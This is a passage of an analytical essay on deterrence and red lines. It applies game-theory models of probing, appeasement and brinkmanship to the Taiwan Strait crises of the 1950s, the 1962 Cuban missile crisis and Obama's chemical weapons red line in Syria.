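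American officials left open whether the United States would defend the offshore islands, hoping that uncertainty would deter an attack. Many American officers thought the islands mattered little to Taiwan's security and that the United States could not hold them without tactical nuclear weapons. A public pledge to defend them might have forced Eisenhower to use such weapons over a few small islands, but if he had publicly refused, China would have known that it could take them.

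American officials were less ambiguous in private. To persuade Chiang to evacuate the Dachens, they assured him that the United States would defend Quemoy and Matsu. More than 70 American ships covered the evacuation in February 1955, and Chinese troops then occupied the islands unopposed. Many officials in Washington saw the operation as a show of strength, but China could just as reasonably have concluded that the United States would rather help its ally withdraw than fight.

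In March, Eisenhower and Dulles, his secretary of state, publicly threatened to use nuclear weapons if war broke out. Tension eased in April after a conciliatory speech by the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai. But the threats may not have prevented anything. Slack cites research suggesting that China neither intended nor was able to attack Quemoy immediately, and it already held the Dachens.

### From the shelling to the escorts

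By the summer of 1958 China had completed a railway to the coast opposite Quemoy and moved fighter aircraft to new airfields nearby. Chiang had put 86,000 troops on Quemoy and 23,000 on Matsu, about a third of his fighting strength, and all of them depended on supplies from Taiwan. China had planned to start shelling in July, but Mao postponed the attack in a letter of 27 July, insisting that China fight only battles it was sure of winning.

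On 21 August Mao asked Ye Fei, the general in charge, whether the bombardment might kill American advisers on Quemoy. Ye said that it might and that he could not remove the risk. Mao thought about it overnight, then told him to go ahead but limit the heaviest shelling to the first few days.

The attack began on 23 August. Halperin, in *1958 Taiwan Straits Crisis*, puts the opening bombardment at about 40,000 shells, though other estimates are as low as 20,000. The next day Chinese guns fired about 30,000 more, aircraft struck Quemoy and torpedo boats sank at least one supply ship. China did not try to land troops. It launched no further air strikes on the island, kept its aircraft from flying beyond it and ordered its forces not to fire on American ships, even those in Chinese waters.

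The United States had gathered six aircraft carriers in the region by early September but did not attack the Chinese guns. Halperin writes that by 28 August American officials on the scene saw supply as the critical problem, because artillery and torpedo boats were preventing ships from unloading at Quemoy. Early in September Dulles announced that the Formosa Resolution allowed the president to protect positions such as Quemoy and Matsu. The announcement sounded firmer than Washington's earlier public statements, but it left Eisenhower to decide whether to protect them.

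China then claimed territorial waters extending twelve miles from its coast, which would have kept American warships away from Quemoy. The United States rejected the claim and began escorting Nationalist convoys on 7 September. Like the Soviet Union during the Berlin airlift, China would now have to risk firing on Americans to stop the supplies.

Chinese gunners found a partial way round the American escorts. In *Inside Story of the Decision Making during the Shelling of Jinmen* (1994), Wu Lengxi, who ran China's state news agency in 1958, recalls Mao saying that he ordered heavy shelling when one escorted convoy reached Quemoy's harbour, and that the American ships turned away and the Nationalist ships suffered heavy losses. Slack, by contrast, concludes that the escorts deterred attacks on convoys as long as American forces were present. Both accounts could be right if the escorts protected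 the convoys at sea but not while they were unloading. Either way, American ships did not return fire, and Chinese gunners aimed only at the Nationalists.

Each side could have done much more damage. According to History News Network, once-censored pages show that American commanders pressed for authority to use nuclear weapons against the mainland if the Communists intensified their attacks. Mao told the visiting Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that he did not intend a major war and would not involve the Soviet Union if one broke out. According to Wu, it was only after receiving this message that Khrushchev warned Eisenhower that the Soviet Union would help China.

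### The October pause

On 30 September Dulles called the large Nationalist garrisons on the islands unwise and said American policy would change if the situation did. Mao and his colleagues read this as an offer to trade Quemoy and Matsu for China's acceptance of a separate Taiwan. They decided to leave the islands in Chiang's hands, which would keep Taiwan connected to the mainland and let China shell the islands whenever it wanted to pressure Washington.

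On 5 October 1958 Mao ordered a two-day pause in the shelling, with no flights off the coast and no public statement, while he watched how the situation developed. On 6 October China announced a seven-day pause so that supplies could reach Quemoy, on condition that no American ships escorted them. The United States announced an end to the escorts on 8 October. Five days later China extended its pause by two weeks.

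The two governments never agreed a ceasefire. The Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, argued that China and the United States were not at war and so had no fire to cease. On 25 October China announced that it would not shell Quemoy's airfield, harbours, ships or beaches on even-numbered days. It might shell them on odd-numbered days, but only if ships or aircraft came. Mao admitted that this sounded like a joke as military policy, but he saw the contest as political. No Americans died in the 1958 crisis, though the shelling wounded at least one.

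### What Mao wanted to find out

Wu provides the clearest evidence that the shelling was a test. He recalls Mao telling senior colleagues on 25 August that its main purpose was "to probe the attitude of the Americans in Washington, testing their determination". Mao pointed out that the wording of the defence treaty left it unclear whether Quemoy and Matsu were covered. He had not announced whether Chinese troops would land, and he meant to decide after seeing how the Americans reacted. This closely matches what George and Smoke call a limited probe.

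Wu published this account 36 years later, and he places several October events in September. Mao's order supports his description of a two-day pause in the shelling but shows that he has the wrong month. The surviving messages from 1958 also confirm that Mao was cautious and wanted to watch the American reaction. They do not state the purpose of the bombardment, so on that point the case depends heavily on Wu's memory.

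Even in Wu's account, Mao gave other reasons. American troops had landed in Lebanon in July, and he wanted to support the Arab countries and teach the United States a lesson. He also wanted to punish the Nationalists for raiding the coast. Time's *Rival Governments Face Off in the Strait* describes him as seeming to rethink the purpose of the shelling each week. In Wu's account, the idea of keeping Chiang on the islands does not come up until October, after Dulles had spoken, and it may have been a way to make the best of an inconclusive result.

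Slack describes three overlapping explanations for the shelling of Quemoy: China was testing American resolve, as Wu recalls Mao saying; it wanted to force the Nationalists to negotiate; and Mao wanted a foreign enemy to build enthusiasm for the Great Leap Forward, his disastrous programme of rapid economic change. For the third, Slack draws on the historian Chen Jian and the political scientist Thomas Christensen. If they are right, Mao wanted a confrontation, and an American response served his purpose. He could still have wanted to learn how the Americans would respond, but he would have had reason to shell Quemoy even if he had already known.

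The test only partly answered Mao's question. After five weeks of shelling and several rounds of talks with American diplomats in Warsaw, he told Wu that the Americans were certain about defending Taiwan but unsure about Quemoy. He had learned that they would accept some danger to keep the garrison supplied and seemed willing to give up the islands in a bargain. He still did not know whether they would fight if Chinese troops landed, but a few days later he declared the probing complete.

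### When a small step can start a war

*Fear, Appeasement, and the Effectiveness of Deterrence* (Gurantz and Hirsch 2017) explains how a seemingly implausible threat to fight for a few small islands might be believable. In its model, the challenger can take a step that has value in itself and would also help it in a later war. The defender doesn't know whether the challenger would then be satisfied or would demand more. The defender might therefore go to war over the step because of what taking it reveals about the challenger.

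To illustrate the reasoning with an invented example, suppose the defender loses 1 if the challenger takes the islands and then stops, 10 if the defender fights for them immediately, and 16 in total if the defender yields and the challenger later attacks from its stronger position. Out of 100 possible challengers, five are belligerent. They would take the islands even if it meant war, and would attack again later if the defender yielded. The other 95 want only the islands and would rather do without them than fight.

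If all the challengers expect the defender to yield, they all take the islands. The defender learns nothing from this, and its average loss from yielding is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.75. Fighting would lose it 10, so it yields.

Now suppose the challengers expect the defender to fight. The 95 with limited aims leave the islands alone, so anyone who still takes them must be belligerent. The defender would lose 16 by yielding to such a challenger but only 10 by fighting, so it fights. The threat is therefore credible, even though the islands are worth only 1 and belligerent challengers are rare. In this example both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what the two sides expect of each other.

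Gurantz and Hirsch also find that fear can benefit the defender. If no challengers were belligerent, the defender in the example would always yield and lose 1. If five in 100 were belligerent and everyone expected the defender to fight, it would lose 10 in those five cases and nothing in the other 95, an average loss of 0.5.

The defender prefers fighting only if more than 60 percent of the challengers who take the islands are belligerent. If three of the 95 limited challengers also take them, the belligerent share is five in eight and the defender fights, but if four do, the share falls to five in nine and it yields. Taking the islands is therefore a useful test of the challenger's aims only if the prospect of war deters nearly all limited challengers. The threshold also depends on the islands' military value. If they gave the challenger no advantage in a later war, the defender's total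 loss from yielding and then fighting would be 11 instead of 16, and it would fight only if more than 90 percent of those taking the islands were belligerent.

### How well the model fits 1958

Quemoy had little value in itself, but losing it could have done the Nationalists great harm because so much of their army was there. Dulles and the CIA feared its fall might bring down Chiang's government, although a State Department study found this unlikely. American officials had also treated attacks on small islands as signs of larger aims. The preamble to Congress's *Joint Resolution* of 1955 cited Chinese declarations that the fighting around the islands was preparation for an attack on Taiwan. According to Wu, Chinese leaders thought in September 1958 that the Americans expected such an attack. Mao said landing on Quemoy was "not a small matter" because it affected larger international issues.

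The shelling was a poor test of China's aims, though. A government with no plan to invade Taiwan could shell Quemoy, stop when it liked and perhaps gain support at home, as Mao's government apparently did. If many challengers with limited aims would have done the same, the shelling was weak evidence that China was belligerent. In the model, the defender then has little reason to go to war, and Eisenhower did not go to war over the shelling.

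Washington would have learned more from a landing, since it risked a direct fight with American forces. Mao did not attempt one, as the model would predict if he expected the Americans to fight and was unwilling to fight them. But he said he would land if circumstances allowed, and by October he preferred to leave Chiang's troops where they were. The crisis therefore doesn't show whether the American threat stopped him, or whether Eisenhower would have carried it out.

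The model also concerns a defender deciding whether to go to war in response, but Eisenhower had an option well short of war. The escorts let him help the garrison without first working out what China ultimately wanted.

It is equally hard to know whether giving up the Dachens in 1955 encouraged the attack on Quemoy. *When to Appease and When to Punish*, by Levine and Ohanian, presents a model in which a larger attack can follow a small one. The model has two kinds of outcome. In one, letting the small attack pass is a sign of weakness, as people commonly suppose, but in the other it is not. Mao's reported remarks in August 1958 concern the wording of the treaty, not the American retreat three years earlier.

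### What the ambiguity gained and lost

Because the United States had made no public promise about the offshore islands, Eisenhower could evacuate the Dachens in 1955 and supply Quemoy in 1958 without breaking his word. Chiang had raised the stakes by stationing large numbers of troops on the islands, but the lack of a firm pledge limited his influence and made it harder for him to draw the United States into a war there.

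The same ambiguity gave Mao more reason to shell Quemoy, because the treaty did not clearly include or exclude the island and he could learn from the American response. It also let him exploit the differences between the allies. He expected each bombardment to make Chiang ask for help and to make the Americans worry about where Chiang might lead them.

China never attacked Taiwan, which the treaty clearly covered, but it seized the Dachens and shelled Quemoy, where the commitment was vague. This pattern suggests that rivals are more likely to test vague commitments, but distance could explain it equally well. Wu recalls Mao saying that China shelled the offshore islands because Taiwan was too far away to bomb. Taiwan would also have been much harder to invade.

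A clearer American pledge might not have prevented the shelling. Mao would have known that the United States would resist a landing, but not necessarily how it would respond to artillery fire that killed a few soldiers each day. He was willing to risk killing American advisers, and he could keep each bombardment small enough that going to war over it would have looked disproportionate. To deter such attacks, the United States would have had to commit itself to fighting over individual bombardments, which its officials had wanted to avoid in 1954.

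## The Cuban missile crisis, 1962

In September 1962 President Kennedy twice warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive weapons in Cuba. Soviet leaders had already approved a plan to do so that spring, and their ships had been carrying troops and equipment to the island since July. American reconnaissance found missile sites there in mid-October. From 16 to 28 October the two governments set new red lines and tested each other's, until Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. The crisis is the standard example of brinkmanship, in which one side deliberately creates a risk of disaster that neither side fully controls.

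### Warnings that came after the decision

Kennedy's *Statement on Cuba* (1962), issued on 4 September, said American intelligence had found anti-aircraft missiles, torpedo boats with short-range missiles and about 3,500 Soviet technicians. It reported no Soviet combat force, no bases and no "offensive ground-to-ground missiles". If that changed, "the gravest issues would arise". In *The President's News Conference* (1962) of 13 September, Kennedy added that the United States would do "whatever must be done" if Cuba became an offensive Soviet base of significant capacity. When a reporter asked whether it would take an overt act to cross the line, Kennedy replied that the presence of offensive missiles would itself change the nature of the threat. The trigger was therefore a military capability, which he defined fairly clearly, but he left the consequence vague.

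The line came about three months after the Soviet leadership had decided to put missiles in Cuba. On 24 May the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, and the chief of the general staff, Matvei Zakharov, submitted their *Memorandum on Deployment of Soviet Forces to Cuba* (1962). It proposed sending 40 launchers, 60 missiles with a nuclear warhead for each, and about 44,000 troops on 70 to 80 ships. The party leadership approved it the same day, subject to Fidel Castro's consent, and gave final approval on 10 June. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Naval Quarantine of Cuba* counts an average of 14 Soviet dry-cargo ships a month calling at Cuban ports from January to July, more than twice that in August, and 46 in September.

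Khrushchev could still have stopped after the warnings. Instead, on 7 September, three days after the first one, he approved six bombers with atomic bombs and three battalions of Luna short-range rockets, for which Malinovsky had proposed nuclear warheads. Under Malinovsky's proposal, the bombs and warheads would leave the Soviet Union on 15 September, after both warnings. But stopping had become much harder, because Khrushchev had already won over his colleagues and Castro, and thousands of his troops were on the island. Kennedy's statement that he had seen no offensive missiles may also have suggested that the concealment was working.

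Kennedy's warnings did not deter the Soviet Union from putting missiles in Cuba, but they did bind him. In a recording of a White House meeting on 16 October, he remarks that he should have said the month before that the United States didn't care about missiles in Cuba. Because he had said it would not allow them, he thought that doing nothing would increase the danger.

A warning in April might have worked better, because Khrushchev had not yet committed himself, but Kennedy had little reason to give one then. He spoke in September because the build-up had become visible and his political opponents were talking about it. Defenders often draw a line when they see a rival moving towards it, and by then the rival may already have decided to cross it.

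### A fait accompli that needed secrecy

Khrushchev wanted a fait accompli, with the missiles in place before Kennedy could react, so Moscow hid the deployment. Its secrecy and huge size distinguish it from a probe, which is small and meant to be noticed.

According to the Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation between Castro and Mikoyan* (1962), Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's deputy, told the Cubans on 4 November that success had depended mainly on secrecy and that the military had said it needed four months. The Soviet government also lied in public, declaring on 11 September that the arms it was sending to Cuba were purely defensive and that it had no need of launch sites outside its own territory. Kennedy (1962) called this statement false in his televised address of 22 October.

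Mikoyan told Castro that the missiles would have been a powerful deterrent if the Americans had not known about them. A weapon can't deter a rival that is unaware of it, but the remark makes sense if Moscow meant to reveal the missiles once they were ready, which is how the Nuclear Museum describes the plan.

Khrushchev seems to have expected Kennedy to accept the missiles once he learned of them. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* points out that the United States had put missiles in Turkey and Italy without much protest from Moscow. Khrushchev also doubted Kennedy's nerve. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he told Soviet officials at the end of 1961 that Kennedy would do anything to prevent nuclear war.

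Mikoyan said the planners had foreseen a blockade. They had no means of breaking one so far from home, he said, so they intended to rely on the United Nations and world opinion, and possibly to take countermeasures in Berlin. Mikoyan was trying to placate an angry ally and may have made the planning sound more thorough than it was. Castro told him that the Cubans had seen no way out of the situation and had never imagined that it would end with the missiles' removal.

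The Soviet plan to hide the missiles relied on bad information about Cuba's palm cover. Mikoyan had objected in May that the cover was too thin to hide the launchers, as HistoryNet recounts. Radchenko and Zubok's *Blundering on the brink* describes how a Soviet missile commander, Igor Statsenko, flew over the sites in July and found the palms 40 to 50 feet apart. He and his colleagues reported the problem, but their report apparently never reached Khrushchev. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, giving Kennedy a few days to act before the missiles were ready.

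### New lines at sea

Kennedy learned of the photographs on 16 October and secretly debated the response with his advisers for six days. On 18 October he met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and read him the September warning without revealing what he knew. Gromyko repeated that Soviet aid was defensive. Gromyko's report the next day, which the Cold War International History Project published, contains no hint that the Americans had found the missiles. According to the Digital Archive's *Minutes of Conversation between the Delegations of the CPCz and the CPSU* (1962), Khrushchev told Czechoslovak leaders on 30 October that Gromyko had lied on the party's orders and had been right to do so.

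In his address of 22 October, Kennedy drew two new lines. He announced a naval "quarantine" of ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba, avoiding the word "blockade", since a blockade can legally be an act of war. He also said that the United States would treat a nuclear missile launched from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack, requiring a "full retaliatory response". Isegoria's *Nations have been known to bluff* reprints a passage in which Schelling presents this as a claim that retaliation would be automatic.

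The quarantine could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, but it left the next decision to Khrushchev. He could turn his ships back, or send them on and leave the US Navy to stop them by force. Before the quarantine took effect on 24 October, he had ordered most of the ships carrying weapons to turn round. When Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, said that day, "We're eyeball-to-eyeball, and the other fellow just blinked," the nearest missile ships were already hundreds of miles away and heading home.

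Other ships kept coming, and Kennedy enforced his line selectively. On 25 October the navy hailed the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* and let it through without boarding after its crew reported carrying only petroleum. An East German passenger ship also passed. On 26 October sailors boarded the *Marucla*, a Lebanese freighter under Soviet charter, found no weapons and let it continue. The boarding showed that the navy would stop ships, but because the *Marucla* wasn't Soviet, it didn't force Moscow to decide whether to resist.

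### 27 October

According to a chronology on ruzhany.info, the CIA thought by the morning of 27 October that five medium-range missile sites were operational. American plans for an air strike provided for 1,190 bombing sorties on the first day.

Around midday a Soviet anti-aircraft missile destroyed a U-2 over eastern Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Khrushchev had not ordered this. Malinovsky and Zakharov's orders of 8 September in effect allowed ballistic missiles to be launched only on "a signal from Moscow", but they let the commander in Cuba decide when to use his air defences. Two of his deputies gave the order to fire on the U-2 when they could not reach him.

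American leaders could not know this, and some of them took the shooting as a deliberate escalation. On 23 October they had agreed that if a missile brought down a U-2, American aircraft would attack the site responsible. Kennedy now held back and waited for Khrushchev to answer his latest message. He had not publicly pledged to retaliate, so he could delay without visibly breaking his word.

The same day, American destroyers hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of these signals, but the crew apparently never received it. The submarine's batteries were nearly flat, it had lost contact with Moscow, and it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, recalled in 2002 that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo.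 By Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down after talking to other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and B-59 surfaced. Other accounts place the most dangerous moment after the submarine surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead, and some Soviet veterans doubt that Savitsky gave the order.

### The exchange that ended it

On 26 October Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy, suggesting that he might withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next morning Moscow radio broadcast a further demand, that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Turkey had agreed in 1959 to take fifteen of these missiles, called Jupiters (Chang and Kornbluh 1998).

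Kennedy publicly accepted the first offer and did not mention the second. That evening his brother Robert, the attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and privately agreed to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. According to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010), the United States would remove them after the Soviet missiles had left Cuba, but would not acknowledge a trade. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal by radio on 28 October. The crisis over the remaining weapons lasted until 20 November, when Kennedy lifted the quarantine after Khrushchev agreed to remove the bombers as well.

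Both leaders hid the Turkish part of the bargain. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes a private letter of 28 October in which Khrushchev tried to put this part of the deal in writing. A related text on Portside mentions recordings of Kennedy telling three former presidents that there was no trade. Khrushchev told the Czechoslovaks that he had dropped the demand about Turkey. As a result, the crisis looked for years like proof that firmness alone had made Moscow retreat.

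The Jupiters' influence is harder to judge. Khrushchev learned of the offer around the time he was deciding to announce the withdrawal, and he might have withdrawn without it. JFK: The Last Speech's *As Seen by the US* dates Khrushchev's decision to remove at least some of the missiles to 25 October, before either side had mentioned Turkey in its letters. He told the Czechoslovaks that he had acted quickly because Castro expected an American attack within a day, which he thought would mean nuclear war.

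### The threat that leaves something to chance

Neither leader could plausibly threaten to start a nuclear war over Cuba, because it would have destroyed his own country too. Schelling had proposed a way round this problem in a 1959 paper for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. As The India Forum (2025) summarises it, a leader who cannot credibly threaten a nuclear strike can still credibly threaten to create a situation that might get out of hand. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", which is also the title of a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict*.

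History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells Thomas Schelling's illustration of two climbers roped together at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can win an argument by threatening to jump, because the jump would kill them both. But one can step closer to the edge, where the ground is slippery, and the partner who is more frightened of falling may give in.

This also lets a party shrink a threat that is too large. If a nuclear war would do 1,000 units of harm to each side, a 1 per cent chance of one does an average of 10 units to each. Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) explain that the size of a threat matters because real threats can fail or be carried out by accident, so a strategist wants the smallest one that will work.

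The political scientist Robert Powell modeled brinkmanship as a formal game. In the basic version, two sides take turns either giving way or raising the shared risk of disaster. Neither side chooses the disaster itself. A side's resolve is the largest risk it will run rather than give way.

Suppose each side would lose 90 in a disaster and nothing by giving way. The first side gains 10 if its rival gives way. If it must run a risk r of disaster to win, holding out is worth 10(1 − r) − 90r = 10 − 100r, so it will accept a risk of up to 10 per cent. The second side has more to gain, 30, so holding out is worth 30 − 120r and it will accept up to 25 per cent. If each knew the other's limit, the first side would give way at once and nobody would run any risk. They raise the risk because neither knows how much the other will accept. Each step shows that a side will tolerate at least that much risk.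 The side with more resolve doesn't always win, because its rival may go further than it expected.

Military strength has almost no role in this version, which is odd because the United States had overwhelming conventional forces near Cuba. In Powell's later model, a side can improve its military chances by committing more force, but this makes nuclear war more likely. A challenger in the model uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. The trade-off between power and risk fits Kennedy's choice in October. An air strike might have destroyed many of the missiles, but it would have killed Soviet soldiers and risked a nuclear reply. The quarantine was safer but could not destroy any missiles.

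### How small risks add up

If a crisis has six steps and each carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of getting through all six is 0.95 to the sixth power, or about 0.735. The total risk of disaster is therefore about 26 per cent.

A leader can end up taking that total risk without ever agreeing to it. The first side in the example above would refuse any gamble with more than a 10 per cent chance of disaster. But if it expects its rival to give way after the next step, a 5 per cent risk is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90, or 5, so it goes ahead. If the rival doesn't give way, the first side faces the same choice again, and the risk it has already survived no longer counts. It can take six steps in this way, although at the start, the prospect of winning only after all six was worth about −16.5 on average.

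Allison reports in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (2022) that Kennedy put the risk of nuclear war between one in three and one in two. A crisis with six equally risky steps would carry that overall risk if each step had a 6.5 to 11 per cent chance of disaster. Nobody can check Kennedy's estimate, because there was only one such crisis. Dixit and colleagues' model also suggests that the crisis came very close to disaster, though its numbers depend on assumptions about what each side wanted and believed.

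The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, and in October 1962 they were not. A frightening event can make leaders more cautious, which lowers the risk of the next step. Kennedy's decision not to retaliate for the downing of the U-2 may be an example. But a frightening event can also raise the risk, because crews and commanders on high alert are more likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

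### Escalation nobody at the top had chosen

Khrushchev chose to send the missiles, and Kennedy chose the quarantine, a clear escalation from diplomacy to the threat of force at sea. Both put their forces on higher alert, but neither ordered anyone to fire on the other side. Soviet officers in Cuba made the decision that led to the crisis's only American death from enemy fire.

Other incidents also came close to escalation. On 27 October a second U-2, on a mission from Alaska, strayed over the Soviet Far East by mistake. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and the American fighters that took off to protect it carried nuclear-tipped missiles. The National Security Archive cites Michael Dobbs's finding that Soviet troops had moved nuclear cruise missiles close to the American base at Guantanamo Bay in case of an invasion. The orders of 8 September required a signal from the General Staff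 before those missiles could strike the base, but did not say who could release the Luna rockets' warheads. An invasion might also have cut communications with Moscow.

Some of these dangers put no pressure on anyone during the crisis. Schelling's threat depends on the rival seeing the risk, and the Americans did not know about B-59's nuclear torpedo or the warheads for the Lunas. Those weapons made a disaster more likely without giving Khrushchev any bargaining advantage, much like the hidden ballistic missiles before October.

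Critics doubt that great wars start by accident. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* notes that Schelling's argument assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war, an idea the historian Marc Trachtenberg has questioned. The Cuban evidence can support either side. In the best-known incidents someone had to decide whether to fire, and those on B-59 and in the White House decided not to. That may mean people usually stop short of disaster, or that the right people happened to be in place in 1962. A participant in the crisis, writing for the Arms Control Association, credited Kennedy's handling of his advisers but concluded that luck also played a significant role.

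The danger pushed both sides into retreat, not just one as in the simple version of the game. The Cold War International History Project (2024) concludes that both leaders stepped back because they felt they were losing control of events. If Khrushchev had decided by 25 October to remove some of the missiles, the quarantine and the American alert were enough to start his retreat. The U-2 was lost on 27 October, and within hours Kennedy was offering to give up the Jupiters.

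## The chemical weapons red line in Syria, 2012–2018

In August 2012 President Barack Obama warned the Syrian government, which was fighting a civil war, against using or moving its chemical weapons. A year later an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a belt of suburbs outside Damascus. Obama prepared to bomb Syria but did not, and Syria agreed to give up the chemical weapons it declared. Critics often cite his decision not to bomb as proof that an unenforced red line invites further challenges.

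### What Obama said

Obama drew the red line at an unscheduled news conference on 20 August 2012. A reporter asked whether he envisaged using the military, even if only to keep Syria's chemical weapons safe. According to the White House transcript, he replied that the red line was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this "would change my calculus". He then spoke of "enormous consequences".

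Obama's warning was vague about both the trigger and the response, whereas Kennedy's warnings over Cuba had named a fairly clear trigger and left the response vague. Obama did not specify how much "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons was, and a change in his calculus need not mean an attack. But he was answering a question about military force, and the press took his answer as a threat to use it. The next day, *Obama warns Syria against using chemical or biological weapons* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) described a red line for "U.S. military intervention".

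The part of the red line about moving chemical weapons soon lapsed. By the end of September the American defence secretary, Leon Panetta, was saying that Syria had moved some of its weapons, apparently to secure them, and the United States did not respond.

### From small attacks to Ghouta

Reports of small chemical attacks began in late 2012. In March 2013 the government and the rebels blamed each other for one at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo. In April the White House told Congress that American intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that Syria had used sarin on a small scale. Obama said that confirmed use would be a "game changer". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama's 'red line' on Syria grows softer* (2013), when a reporter asked if that meant military action, he said it meant rethinking the options. In June his administration concluded that Syria had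 used chemical weapons several times, killing 100 to 150 people. It promised the rebels military support but did not threaten to strike.

The small attacks look like probes, or like attempts to exploit the room that President Obama's phrase "a whole bunch" had left for limited use. Both readings are guesses, because no public record shows how President Bashar al-Assad and his commanders made these decisions. The mild American response gave them some reason to think that further small attacks would go unpunished.

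The Ghouta attack took place on 21 August 2013. The American government put the dead at 1,429, while French intelligence could confirm at least 281 from videos. United Nations inspectors, already in Damascus to investigate the earlier incidents, established that rockets had delivered sarin. Assad's government denied responsibility. In its published assessment, the American government suggested that the Syrian government's frustration at failing to clear rebels from the suburbs may have contributed to the attack. If so, the attack's main purpose was military, and it tested Obama's commitment only as a side effect.

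### Two legislatures

The British prime minister, David Cameron, wanted to join an American strike and asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle. On 29 August it refused, by 285 votes to 272. Two days later Obama announced that he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress for approval. The Senate's foreign relations committee voted 10 to 7 in favour, but neither chamber held a full vote.

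Eisenhower obtained authority to fight for Taiwan in advance in 1955, but Obama asked for authority only after the line had been crossed, when a refusal would have exposed the threat as empty. The public also opposed a strike. According to Time's *Obama Admits Public Opposition To Syria Strike (Transcript)*, he compared the case for bombing to the case for stopping the Rwandan genocide, which he thought would not have polled well either. His stated aim was only to prevent further chemical attacks. Chemical weapons had caused a small fraction of the war's more than 110,000 deaths by then.

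International law made the threat harder to carry out. Robinson, Diehl and Pack argue in *Crossing the Red Line* that an American strike on Syria would have been illegal under virtually any scenario, because the United States was not defending itself and Russia could veto Security Council approval. A rival that knows this may doubt the threat. But governments have gone to war without the Council's approval, so the doubt need not be great.

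Obama also tried to share responsibility for the red line. "I didn't set a red line; the world set a red line," he said in Stockholm on 4 September, pointing to the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Greenberg (2013), in *In Context*, observes that Obama was explaining why chemical weapons deserved a red line and never denied having used the phrase. Obama also said that the credibility of Congress and the international community was at stake, not his own.

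### The weapons Syria gave up

On 9 September the American secretary of state, John Kerry, said that Assad could avoid a strike by handing over all his chemical weapons within a week, but added that Assad would not do it. Russia, Assad's main ally, took up the idea the same day, and Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote. The United States and Russia agreed a plan on 14 September. Syria then joined the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the ban.

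Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of them left the country in June 2014, and the crew of an American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised about 600 tonnes at sea. No one had removed such a large arsenal from a country during a civil war before.

But the declaration was incomplete. Syria named 26 sites, and the OPCW later suspected about 100 more, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and UN News' *Syria* reports that some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. The new government had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs by September, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

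### The attacks and strikes that followed

Chemical attacks resumed in the spring of 2014, before the last shipment had left. Most used chlorine, which Syria could legally keep for civilian purposes but not use as a weapon. The Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin counted at least 336 chemical attacks in the war up to early 2019. It blamed the government for about 98 percent of them and found that about 90 percent came after Ghouta.

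On 4 April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. Three days later President Donald Trump ordered the launch of 59 cruise missiles at the airfield that American officials said the attacking aircraft had used. On 7 April 2018 a chlorine attack in Douma killed 43 people, according to a later count by the OPCW. Syria and Russia denied that the attack had happened. A week after the attack, the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites linked to the chemical weapons programme.

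Assad may have learned from the strikes where the line was in practice. Investigators have not publicly confirmed a large sarin attack after April 2017, but chlorine attacks continued until Douma. They became rare after the second strike, although the United States accused Syria of one more in May 2019. The government also needed such weapons less after it retook the rebel suburbs of Damascus in the spring of 2018, so the timing alone does not show how much of the decline was due to the strikes.

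Neither strike led to a wider war, even though Russian forces had been fighting for Assad since 2015. American commanders warned Russia before the 2017 strike and chose targets away from Russian troops. Neither Russia nor Syria hit American forces in return. Both strikes were escalations, since the United States bombed the Syrian state in response to attacks on Syrians, but they ended within hours.

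### Did the red line fail?

Critics argue that the red line failed because Assad crossed it and no strike followed. He stayed in power, kept some chemical weapons and used chlorine for years. Defenders of the decision not to strike reply that the threat of a strike removed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which bombing could not have done. Robinson and his co-authors note that bombing chemical weapons facilities might have released the agents and killed civilians.

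The two sides are partly judging different threats. The 2012 warning was meant to deter Syria from using chemical weapons, and it plainly failed at Ghouta. The September 2013 threat was an attempt at compellence, because it was meant to make Syria give the weapons up. It largely succeeded with the declared stockpile, although Schelling thought compellence was harder than deterrence.

Assad's reasons for giving way when Congress seemed likely to refuse to authorize a strike are less clear. He may have feared that Obama would strike anyway. He may also have thought he was conceding little, since the deal left him in power, made him a necessary partner in the disarmament and let him hide a reserve. The discoveries of 2026 lend some support to this second explanation, but nobody yet knows how much he hid, so they do not show that he kept most of his arsenal. France's delegate told the Security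 Council that inspectors were only beginning to uncover what he had hidden.

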